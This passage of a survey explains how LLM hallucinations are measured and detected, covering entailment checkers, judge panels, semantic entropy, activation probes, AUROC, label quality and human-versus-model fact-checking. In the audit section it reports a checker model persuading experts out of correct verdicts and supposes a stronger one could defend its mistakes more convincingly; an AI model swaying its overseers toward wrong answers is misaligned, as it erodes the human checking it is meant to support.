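Many checkers treat this as a problem of entailment. A text entails a statement if someone who accepts the text has to accept the statement too. An example in Vectara's *HHEM v2* has a source which reports that people are catching goldfish of up to 2 kg, and koi carp of up to 8 kg and one meter in length. A model's summary gives the goldfish the weight and length of the carp. An entailment model would handle it as follows:

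1. Before it sees any summary, the model trains on many pairs of texts that people have labeled. The label is "entailed" if the first text guarantees the second, "contradicted" if it rules it out, and "neutral" if it does neither.
2. The program joins the source and one sentence of the summary into a single input, so the model can relate "8 kg" in the summary to the words around "8 kg" in the source.
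3. The model gives a probability for each label. For the goldfish it might give 5% for entailed, 80% for contradicted and 15% for neutral.
4. The program accepts the sentence if the probability of "entailed" is above a chosen cutoff, and then repeats the process for the next sentence.

Neutral sentences count as hallucinations too. In another of Vectara's examples, the source is a remark about having a burger for lunch, and the summary adds that Apollo 11 put astronauts on the moon. That is true, but the source doesn't mention it.

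Long documents are hard to check with this method because older entailment models accept only short inputs. A program can split the document into passages, compare the sentence being checked with each one, and keep the best match. This fails when the sentence combines facts from two distant passages, since neither passage entails it alone.

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained a small model, MiniCheck, to check claims that depend on several sentences in a document. GPT-4 wrote the training documents, including versions that lacked one of the necessary sentences. MiniCheck has 770 million parameters and roughly matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of human-labeled claims, at about a four-hundredth of the cost.

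### What a small checker misses

Vectara, which sells search software to businesses, offers another small checker, HHEM. It scores each summary from 0 to 1, and version 2 adjusts the scores so that 0.8 should mean an 80% chance that the summary is faithful. According to the company, scoring a summary usually takes less than 50 milliseconds, while a judge based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 takes several seconds.

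Vectara's own tests show what this speed costs. On AggreFact, a collection of labeled summaries, HHEM v2 had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 73%, compared with 80% for GPT-4. The results for the summaries in RAGTruth, another labeled collection, differ far more:

| Checker | Share of its alarms that were right | Share of hallucinations it caught |
|---|---|---|
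| HHEM v2 | 81% | 11% |
| GPT-4 | 47% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 1% |

Dividing the second share by the first gives the number of alarms per real hallucination. HHEM raised 13 alarms for every 100 hallucinations in the collection, and GPT-4 raised 175. A hallucination rate estimated from these alarms would be about an eighth of the true rate with HHEM and almost twice the true rate with GPT-4.

With a lower cutoff, HHEM would catch more hallucinations but also raise more false alarms. An evaluator could also average the scores instead of counting alarms, which should give about the right rate if the scores are true probabilities. But Vectara adjusted the scores on these same two collections, so its figures don't show whether the scores are reliable on other summaries.

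This affects published rates such as the 4.8% that TechRadar reported for Grok 4. That figure comes from Vectara's leaderboard, which uses an HHEM model to check the summaries. Later versions of HHEM may well catch more errors than version 2 did, but a low rate on such a leaderboard can mean either that the summaries are faithful or that the checker missed errors in them.

### Panels of judges

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) uses large models as judges instead. Each of its 1,719 prompts includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, such as to summarize the document or answer a question about it. The reply may use only information from the document. The judges first reject replies that don't address the request, because a vague reply can be faithful to the document but still useless. They then decide whether the document supports everything in the reply.

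The original panel had one judge each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the final score is the average of their results. Google DeepMind chose judges from different companies because models tend to favor their own output. If one judge scores its own company's model too highly, averaging reduces that advantage to a third. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that all three judges make, such as overlooking the same footnote.

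Artificial Analysis now applies the idea to professional work. In one of its tests, models write legal documents for 120 private tasks, and three judges grade each document against a list of criteria. Since version 1.1, judges also compare every document with the source files, and a single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. A law firm might view an invented citation the same way, but the score no longer shows how many statements were unsupported.

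### Six types of metric and 37 models

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared six types of automatic measure on conversations and question answering. The simplest count the words a reply shares with its source. They would do badly on the goldfish summary, because every word of the false sentence appears in the source. Others compare meanings, generate questions to check whether the reply and the source give the same answers, use trained checkers, or ask GPT-4 to judge the reply.

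People had labeled five sets of replies. The table shows how well each measure agreed with their labels. A score of about 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure | How it works | Worst set | Best set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Gives a verdict as a judge | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | Combines the other five | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Q² | Compares answers to generated questions | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
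| Critic | Entailment model trained on conversations | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| K-BertScore | Compares the meaning of reply and source | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| UniEval consistency | Trained checker | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

GPT-4 was the only measure that stayed well above chance on all five sets. Its lead in the averages means less, because Kulkarni and colleagues used a different statistic to score GPT-4 and Critic than they used for the other four measures.

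The main risk of a small trained checker is that it can fail on data unlike its training data. Critic did well on the three sets from Begin, a collection of conversations similar to its training data, but no better than chance on the two sets from another collection, HaluEval. Testing it only on Begin would not have revealed this failure.

Good agreement can also be misleading. UniEval consistency and K-BertScore labeled every reply in two of the Begin sets as a hallucination. Because most of those replies were hallucinations, the two measures looked fairly accurate even though they didn't distinguish hallucinations from other replies.

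Kulkarni and colleagues then applied the measures to new replies from 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. These replies had no human labels, so the measures could only be compared with each other, and they mostly disagreed. For example, when Gemma models declined to answer, as they often did, their replies scored low on K-BertScore because they resembled no reference answer, but higher on Critic and GPT-4 because they contained no falsehood. A cautious model can therefore look better or worse than its rivals depending on the measure.

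The study doesn't include summaries, and all the models in it are now old. Its case for using a large model as the judge is still consistent with Vectara's numbers, in which GPT-4 caught far more hallucinations than HHEM but also raised many more false alarms.

### Where a stored truth falls short

Neither shortcut measures how often a model invents things in a long answer written from memory. AA-Omniscience prompts models to give only the answer, so it doesn't test the end of a biography, where Min and colleagues found more errors. A summary checker can check long text, but only against a document that covers everything the text should contain.

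Stored answers also cover only the questions someone thought to ask. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports on tests in which the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, compared chatbots' answers with official government sources. Many answers were correct, but the quality varied a lot, especially on specialized and less common queries. The chatbots also rarely gave "I don't know" as an answer. A test of mostly common questions would have missed much of this.

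Errors in the reference make the measured hallucination rate less accurate. A summary checker would count it as an error if a model corrected the misprinted title of Taylor Swift's album. A wrong stored answer also penalizes a model for being right, and this problem gets worse as models improve. If 2% of the 3,000 stored answers in AA-Omniscience were wrong, a model that knew the right ones would get 60 undeserved errors. That would be a sixth of the roughly 360 answers that were marked wrong for Fable.

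Search makes short questions much easier. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes a substantial gap between models' results with search and from memory. With search, GPT-5 already answers nearly all of SimpleQA correctly. AA-Omniscience withholds search, so it tests recall from memory, which matters less to people whose chatbot looks things up. The benchmark may not stay difficult for long either. The best accuracy rose from 39% in November 2025 to 79% a year later, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions in between.

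### The same question on different days

A chatbot can answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next, because its word choice is partly random, its search results change, and the company updates the model. A tester who asks each question only once will record whichever answer happens to come up.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks chatbots the same questions every day. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists five criteria for the answers: factuality, consistency, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, and civic responsibility. Consistency means that a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question. Civic responsibility includes balance on democratically important questions.

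For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and people graded the replies by hand against prepared answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some gave outdated figures as current, or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

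Publishing a correction doesn't reliably stop chatbots from repeating a false claim. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, and several models repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published articles about those claims.

Daily repetition is especially important for a test with so few questions. If a chatbot has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on a single run through 22 questions will typically be about 9 percentage points too high or too low. On 3,000 questions, the typical error is less than 1 point because lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that the net score barely moved, so they decided that one run was enough. That is reasonable for ranking models, but many individual answers can change between runs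 even when the total is steady, which matters to a user who asks a question only once.

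## Can a model's own uncertainty reveal its hallucinations?

If a chatbot's answer to the same question changes between attempts, the answer is probably a guess. Several methods use signs of uncertainty like this to look for hallucinations without searching for evidence or storing the right answers.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the idea with two unfinished sentences. A language model gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a", but many professions are about equally likely after "John Smith is a". So when the model answers several times, it may call Smith a carpenter in one answer and a lawyer in the next, but it calls Messi a footballer every time.

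To test this, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each. They used ChatGPT to judge whether each of the 20 versions supported each sentence of the original passage. A sentence's score is the share of versions that don't support it. If 15 of the 20 versions don't support the sentence that Ilona Varga won a gold medal in Vienna, it scores 0.75.

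People found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so flagging sentences at random would be right 73% of the time. Averaged over all possible cutoffs, about 93% of the sentences SelfCheckGPT flagged contained errors, compared with 83% to 88% for measures based on the probabilities GPT-3 gave its own words. But when Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 versions with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation between the method's scores and people's scores for whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

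### Grouping answers by meaning

Comparing exact wordings exaggerates a model's uncertainty, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much the meaning varies instead:

1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A second model compares the answers, and the program puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
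3. The program calculates the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread among them.

If p is a group's share of the answers, the formula is:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where Σ means adding up the terms for all groups. (A fuller version weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting works about as well.)

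Suppose we ask a model ten times what year Ilona Varga described her four mosses. It answers 1931 seven times, 1934 twice and 1929 once. The three terms in the entropy sum are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy of ten answers can range from 0, when they are all identical, to 2.30, when they are all different.

If a model answered "1931" ten times when the right year is 1934, it would look perfectly certain and be wrong every time. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly acknowledge this limit. They built the method to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

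The grouping can also fail. When a model answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, some of its answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The program put these in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although the answers agreed.

### AUROC

Researchers usually evaluate these detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

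Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

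Those answers were about a sentence long. The method is much less attractive for longer text because it requires many more model calls. Farquhar and colleagues had to split biographies into claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collect three new answers to every question. A response with 23 claims would need at least 69 new answers, more than the 60 calls VeriScore makes in total.

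It also becomes less accurate. In *TruthTorchLM*, Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025) measured an AUROC of 0.80 or 0.81 on trivia questions, depending on the model, but 0.68 on biographies. Having the model state its confidence did slightly better on the biographies, at 0.70 and 0.72. The labels for the biography claims came from SAFE, the Google-based pipeline, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in SAFE's labels.

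### Errors that never vary

Semantic entropy is much worse at detecting errors when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had models answer each question 16 times and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied, and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent.

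That drop is almost inevitable. Self-consistent errors have close to zero entropy by definition, while some right answers vary a little, so the detector tends to rank those right answers as riskier. More worryingly, across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. An evaluator who tracked hallucinations by semantic entropy alone would therefore overestimate the improvement.

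*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that a significant share of hallucinations occur with high certainty even when the model has the correct knowledge.

A second model can catch some of these errors, because models seldom make the same ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. But checking with another model doesn't use the first model's own uncertainty.

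### Reading a model's activations

A language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token it writes. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate the chance that the text is wrong. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights using text in which someone has already marked the errors. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe can flag a doubtful date as soon as the model writes it.

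*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. It also tried a stronger version with adapters, small trainable additions to the model itself. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (long medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) |
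|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes' result on HealthBench is encouraging because they were not trained on any HealthBench answers. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones.

It is less clear that these probes detect the model's own uncertainty. Obeso and colleagues also ran one model's text through a second model and used the second model's probe to detect hallucinations. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when they used a model's probe on that model's own text. Much of what the probes detect must therefore be visible to any model that reads the text, such as a suspiciously specific detail about an obscure subject.

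The probes also target single details, so they can miss false claims that link real people and things. For example, the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023 is false but contains no invented name.

Judging a whole long answer seems harder than judging a single detail. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) used the same labeled answers, which had a median length of about 740 tokens, and counted an answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked details lacked support. Its best probe had an AUROC of 0.78 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.74 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

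Like other small trained checkers, probes often do worse on unfamiliar material, partly because they can learn shortcuts. If wrong answers in the training set tend to be long, a probe can score well by detecting length. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) removed this shortcut by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the word fits. Each answer is equally likely to be followed by the right word or the wrong one, so its length no longer helps the probe.

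Their probes for three small models were trained only on TriviaQA. On two other question sets, the probes had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.74, which beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons but was still far from reliable. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports weaker results, with every method it analyzed performing close to random on unfamiliar data.

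### From a ranking to a rate

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how many answers are wrong. In the five-answer example, the true hallucination rate is 40%. Flagging every score above 0.45 gives an estimate of 40%, which is correct only by luck, since a threshold of 0.35 gives 60% and a threshold of 0.2 gives 80%. The AUROC is 0.83 regardless of the threshold.

Rescaling the scores doesn't remove the problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) converts semantic entropy into a confidence score between 0 and 1, and predicts a hallucination when the score falls below a threshold. The ten answers about Varga's mosses would get a confidence of 0.65. That score measures how well the answers agree, not a 65% chance of being right. Finding out how often answers with that score are right requires graded answers. Any confidence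 threshold has to be checked against graded answers too, including the one FaStfact uses to decide which claims need a search.

Even a well-tested threshold gives a biased rate, and as with FActScore's judges, the bias depends on the model under test. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the real details, the best probe by Obeso and colleagues catches 72% of the hallucinated ones in LongFact answers. Suppose two models each write 1,000 details:

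- If 100 are hallucinated, the probe flags 72 of them and 90 real ones, for a measured rate of 16% instead of 10%.
- If 400 are hallucinated, it flags 288 of them and 60 real ones, for a measured rate of 35% instead of 40%.

The probe overstates the better model's hallucination rate and understates the worse model's, so the two look more alike than they are. An evaluator with labeled data can correct for this.

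A good ranking can still help users, because a chatbot can use it to decline the riskiest questions. But Obeso and colleagues found that reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way would mean losing about half of the correct answers.

### How much depends on the labels

An AUROC is only as good as the labels that determine which answers count as wrong. Many studies create these labels with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches the stored answer in the same order. An answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. If the stored answer is "1934" and the model replies "Ilona Varga described them in 1934", only one of the six words matches, so this correct answer scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination.

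In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) labeled the same answers with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o mini as a judge, then compared the detectors' AUROCs under the two sets of labels. The table shows three of their six detectors, averaged over three question sets. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's own words were, and Eigenscore measures how much its activations vary between attempts.

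| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Eigenscore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, comes from perplexity on one question set with Mistral, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues divided the difference by the lower number. As a share of the original score, the drop is 31%. But an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over random guessing. For Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better with the judge's labels, so the drop isn't universal.

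Eigenscore agreed with the ROUGE-L labels partly because both tracked answer length. ROUGE-L marked answers of more than 100 tokens as hallucinations whether or not they were right, and Eigenscore's scores correlated strongly with length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral). In one test, repeating the same sentences several times raised an AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96. Length is still somewhat informative, because wrong answers tended to be longer. When the judge supplied the labels and the prompt included worked examples, the average length of a model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy's 0.77 and 0.73.

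To see which labels were better, three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that the judge's agreement with them was 0.72 and ROUGE-L's was 0.14, apparently on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both methods caught 96% of the real hallucinations, but only 74% of the answers the judge flagged were hallucinations, compared with 40% for ROUGE-L. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both probably do better on ordinary answers.

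### Probes that learn from a judge

Using a judge model instead of word overlap gives better labels, but it makes the evaluation of probes circular when the same judge labels both the training and the test answers. VeriFastScore had the same problem, since it was trained on VeriScore's verdicts and then tested against them. Obeso and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and mark each detail in both sets of answers as supported, not supported or lacking information. They counted the last two as hallucinations, so a probe can score higher by flagging true but obscure details that Claude couldn't find.

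To check Claude's labels, a person independently labeled 50 details and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In another check, using Wikipedia passages with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the probe's AUROC of 0.90. If Claude made random mistakes at the rates in the Wikipedia test, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of at most about 0.82 against Claude's labels. Either Claude labels ordinary answers more accurately than doctored Wikipedia passages, or the probe has learned to predict some of Claude's mistakes. Only a larger set of human labels could show which explanation is right.

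*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods and found that four of six popular test sets put the right answer in the prompt, so a program that only compared wordings could reach an AUROC of up to 0.98. The other two sets don't have this flaw. An automated judge labeled one of them, HaluBench, and the two best probes reached about 0.91 on it. People labeled the other, RAGTruth, and all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, which is roughly chance. The difference in labeling may not fully explain this gap, because RAGTruth tests faithfulness to supplied documents and each comparison used only 500 examples.

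### Cost and access

To check a typical eight-sentence passage, SelfCheckGPT has to sample 20 more passages and make 160 yes-or-no judgements. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that this is computationally heavy, though four extra passages worked almost as well as 20.

Fujikawa and Sato timed both approaches on short answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama took 0.40 seconds to write an answer and 0.41 seconds with their probe running. A detector that collected four more answers and compared their meanings took 13.73 seconds. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe added no measurable time to the 6.12 seconds per answer, while the sampling method took 42 seconds in total. Training the probe took two to four minutes, not counting collecting and labeling answers, which is most of the work.

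But a probe needs access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to outsiders. Bouchard and Chauhan note that many commercial interfaces don't even reveal token probabilities. Outside evaluators can still use sampling, which needs only the text, or feed the text into an open model that has a probe. The results of Obeso and colleagues suggest that the second option could work, but their probes did worse on text from larger models, so the answers of today's leading models would probably be the hardest to check this way.

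## Are models or people the better fact-checkers?

Researchers usually test a probe or any other automated checker against people's judgments of which statements are false. If the checker and a person disagree, researchers count it as the checker's error. This assumes that people check facts better than the models do, which is no longer obvious.

Models have some clear advantages. A model can read dozens of documents for one claim without losing concentration, and it lists claims thoroughly. Fan and colleagues compared their program's list of claims with lists that two postgraduates made from the same ten answers. The program found every claim the postgraduates found, including four that one of them had missed, and three valid claims that both had missed. It included only one claim that it should have left out.

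### How often judges and people agree

The usual argument for trusting a judge model's verdicts is that they match people's verdicts nearly as often as people match each other. In the HalluHard test, the two postgraduates agreed on 92.5% of claims about whether the cited source supported the content. The judge, which reads the cited sources, agreed with their consensus on 87.9%. On whether the source existed as described, the two postgraduates agreed with each other on 93.5% of claims, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0%.

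Fan and colleagues also tried two other judges on the same content. An OpenAI model with web search agreed with the consensus on 84.9% of claims. SAFE, the older pipeline that reads only search snippets, agreed on 81.8%. The best and worst of the three judges differ by about seven claims, so the ranking is unreliable.

Many of the disagreements are about how strict to be. One answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice that teachers should treat struggle as normal and ask guiding questions, and added sample questions for a physics class. The judge rejected the claim because the sample questions aren't in the book, while the people accepted it as a fair paraphrase. On a legal claim, the judge accepted a summary of a ruling about the product name "Fish-Fri", but the human reviewer rejected it because the summary turned the ruling into a broader rule about puns. The two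 postgraduates also differed mostly over strictness. A more precise definition of "supports" would probably settle many of these cases, but a better model or a more careful person would not.

Wan and colleagues compared people's labels with those from FaStfact, their pipeline that searches for evidence only when a claim is uncertain. The labels, which include "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence", matched exactly for 85.3% of claims. Agreement rises to 92.9% if all the labels for unsupported claims count as one. The higher figure is relevant to a hallucination rate that counts every unsupported claim, but the lower one is a better guide if the rate counts only refuted claims.

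The highest agreement comes from a study of computer code. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave models impossible programming requests, such as using a software package that doesn't exist. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, classified each reply as a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer, and matched the researchers' labels on 130 of 138 replies (94%). But the judge had a note explaining why each request was impossible, so its task was closer to grading against a stored answer than to finding evidence. Agreement was only 67% on the finer question of whether a hallucinating model had warned the user.

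| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with people | How people made their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Whether a research source supports a claim | 87.9% | Two people worked independently |
| Fan and colleagues | Whether a legal source supports a claim | 86% | One person reviewed the judge's verdicts |
| Wan and colleagues | Whether a claim has support | 92.9% | Annotators reviewed the pipeline's output |
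| Dasu and colleagues | Whether a reply is a hallucination, a refusal or correct | 94% | The researchers labeled replies, then rechecked those where the judge disagreed |

The last column matters as much as the percentages, because only the postgraduates worked independently of the judge from start to finish. Someone who reviews a verdict may accept it without much thought. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the agreement but never lower it, because nobody rechecks the cases where the person and the judge agreed but may have made the same mistake.

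### Agreement by chance

Raw agreement can also make a useless judge look good. If 90% of the claims in a test are true, a judge that accepts every claim without reading it will agree with a perfectly accurate person 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the two would agree if each gave verdicts at random, in the same proportions as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

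In the example, the person accepts 90% of claims and the judge accepts 100%. By chance, both would accept a claim 0.9 × 1 = 90% of the time and both would reject one 0.1 × 0 = 0% of the time. The expected agreement is therefore 90%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.

The code study does much better. The researchers labeled 45 replies as hallucinations, 41 as refusals and 52 as correct, while the judge's totals were 47, 44 and 47. Because the three labels were used about equally often, random verdicts would agree only 33.4% of the time. The actual agreement was 94.2%, so kappa is (0.942 − 0.334) ÷ (1 − 0.334), or 0.91.

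Two sets of results can look further apart in percentage agreement than in kappa. FaStfact agreed with people on 96.0% of claims from HelloBench's open-ended tasks, but on only 87.5% of claims from biographies. People found support for 89% of the HelloBench claims, so a judge that accepted every claim would agree with them 89% of the time. In the biographies, supported and unsupported claims were much closer to evenly split. If FaStfact accepts about the same share of claims as people do, kappa is roughly 0.79 for HelloBench and 0.75 for the biographies, which means most of the gap in percentage agreement comes from the mix of claims.

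Kappa also depends on the share of claims that are true. A judge that accepts 95% of true claims and rejects 80% of false ones has a kappa of 0.75 if half of the claims are true, but 0.36 if 98% are, even though the judge is no worse. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share in this way, so a study that reports both is more useful than one that reports only agreement or kappa.

These numbers measure agreement with the human annotators, so they don't show when the annotators were wrong. A judge's agreement score drops if it catches an error they missed, and rises if it makes the same mistake they did.

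### Testing the specialists

Huang and colleagues measured how often experts are wrong by hiding claims with known answers among the claims the experts were checking. The experts were the project's doctoral students, who worked in fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each checked three reports on their own research questions. The researchers picked about 40 claims from each report, favoring those central to its argument and those a model had flagged as likely errors.

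About a quarter of the claims in the final test set were hidden checks, 143 in total, of which 120 were false and 23 were true. To make a false one, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and introduced a typical mistake, such as a wrong citation, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualifier. They only had to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong, which is far easier than checking an unfamiliar claim. For the true ones, they chose narrow statements with a citation, and both a model and a person confirmed that the cited source supported them. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims, the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers.

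Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They had picked the reports themselves, knew full pay depended on passing hidden tests, and reported high confidence in their verdicts.

The experts gave 87 right answers and 56 wrong ones. Only 23 of the hidden claims were true, so in at least 33 of the wrong answers an expert must have accepted a planted error. The experts' false support rate was therefore between 28% and 47%. The small automated checkers EAVer and VeriFastScore have rates within that range, but they were tested on easier material.

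### The audit procedure

The experts did much better when they had a model's arguments to assess. Huang and colleagues call their procedure Audit-then-Score, and each round works as follows:

1. A model checks every claim and gives a verdict with its reasons and evidence.
2. If the verdict differs from the one on record, the dispute goes to the expert.
3. The expert compares the two arguments and changes the recorded verdict only if the model's case is stronger.
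4. The researchers then score the model against the updated verdicts.

Three audits followed the unaided round, each with a stronger checker. DeepFact-Eval is Huang and colleagues' own checker, and SmolAgents is a general tool that can search and visit websites. The experts didn't know how good each model was. They were warned in their instructions that both the model's verdicts and their own earlier ones contained mistakes.

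| Round | Checker whose verdicts the experts audited | Hidden claims judged correctly | Claims that needed expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

A breakdown of the 143 hidden claims in the first audit shows where the improvement came from:

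- On 40 claims the expert had been wrong and the model was right. The expert switched to the right answer on 32 of them.
- On 23 claims the expert had been right and the model was wrong. The expert gave way on 4 of them.
- On 64 claims both were right, and the answer stayed right.
- On 16 claims both were wrong, and the answer stayed wrong.

The model alone was right on 104 claims, or 73%, making it more accurate than the unaided experts. The experts who audited it reached 80%, better than either alone.

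### What the audits leave uncertain

Of the 143 hidden claims, 84% were false, which is an unusually high share. The experts finally judged only 27% of the ordinary claims and true hidden claims in the test set to be unsupported. Someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84% on them, so an expert could have improved a lot just by becoming more suspicious. An auditor who caught 95% of false claims but also rejected 30% of true ones would score 91% on the hidden claims, but only 77% on a set where 27% of claims were false. Huang and colleagues don't give separate results for true and false claims, so the 90.9% may not apply to ordinary checking.

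Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The researchers based them on mistakes they had seen in real reports, which makes them more realistic. But a model's own mistake usually fits the rest of its report, while an altered sentence may clash with the sentences around it.

A persuasive model could also talk an expert out of the right answer. SmolAgents did this on 4 of the 23 claims where it could have, or 17%. That isn't many, but SmolAgents was the weakest of the three checkers, and a stronger one might defend its mistakes more convincingly. The auditing also meant that DeepFact-Eval's arguments partly shaped the recorded verdicts, which Huang and colleagues then used to measure DeepFact-Eval's accuracy. They acknowledge that repeated updates could tune the labels to a model's style of reasoning, which is one reason they plan to bring the experts back.

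It's also unclear how much of the improvement required a person. When Huang and colleagues replaced the experts with models, accuracy after auditing was again higher than the audited model's own. A weak model auditing a strong one did about as well as a strong model auditing a weak one. The main benefit may come from having two separately researched arguments to compare, whether a person or a model compares them. The experts may also have improved partly because they looked at the same claims again.

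### Overturning older labels

If specialists miss this many errors in their own fields, older test sets probably contain wrong labels too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) rechecked two sets of news summaries long used to test hallucination detectors: QAGS-C, with 235 summaries, and SummEval, with 1,600. Three experts had assessed each summary for consistency with its article.

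GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary again, giving a reason and quoting any words the article didn't support. Two people then reviewed summaries where the two models and the original label did not all agree. They covered all 41 of these in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

| Who disagreed with the original label | Labels overturned, QAGS-C | Labels overturned, SummEval |
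|---|---|---|
| Both models | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| One model | 7 of 20 | 23 of 37 |
| Total | 22 of 41 | 78 of 100 |

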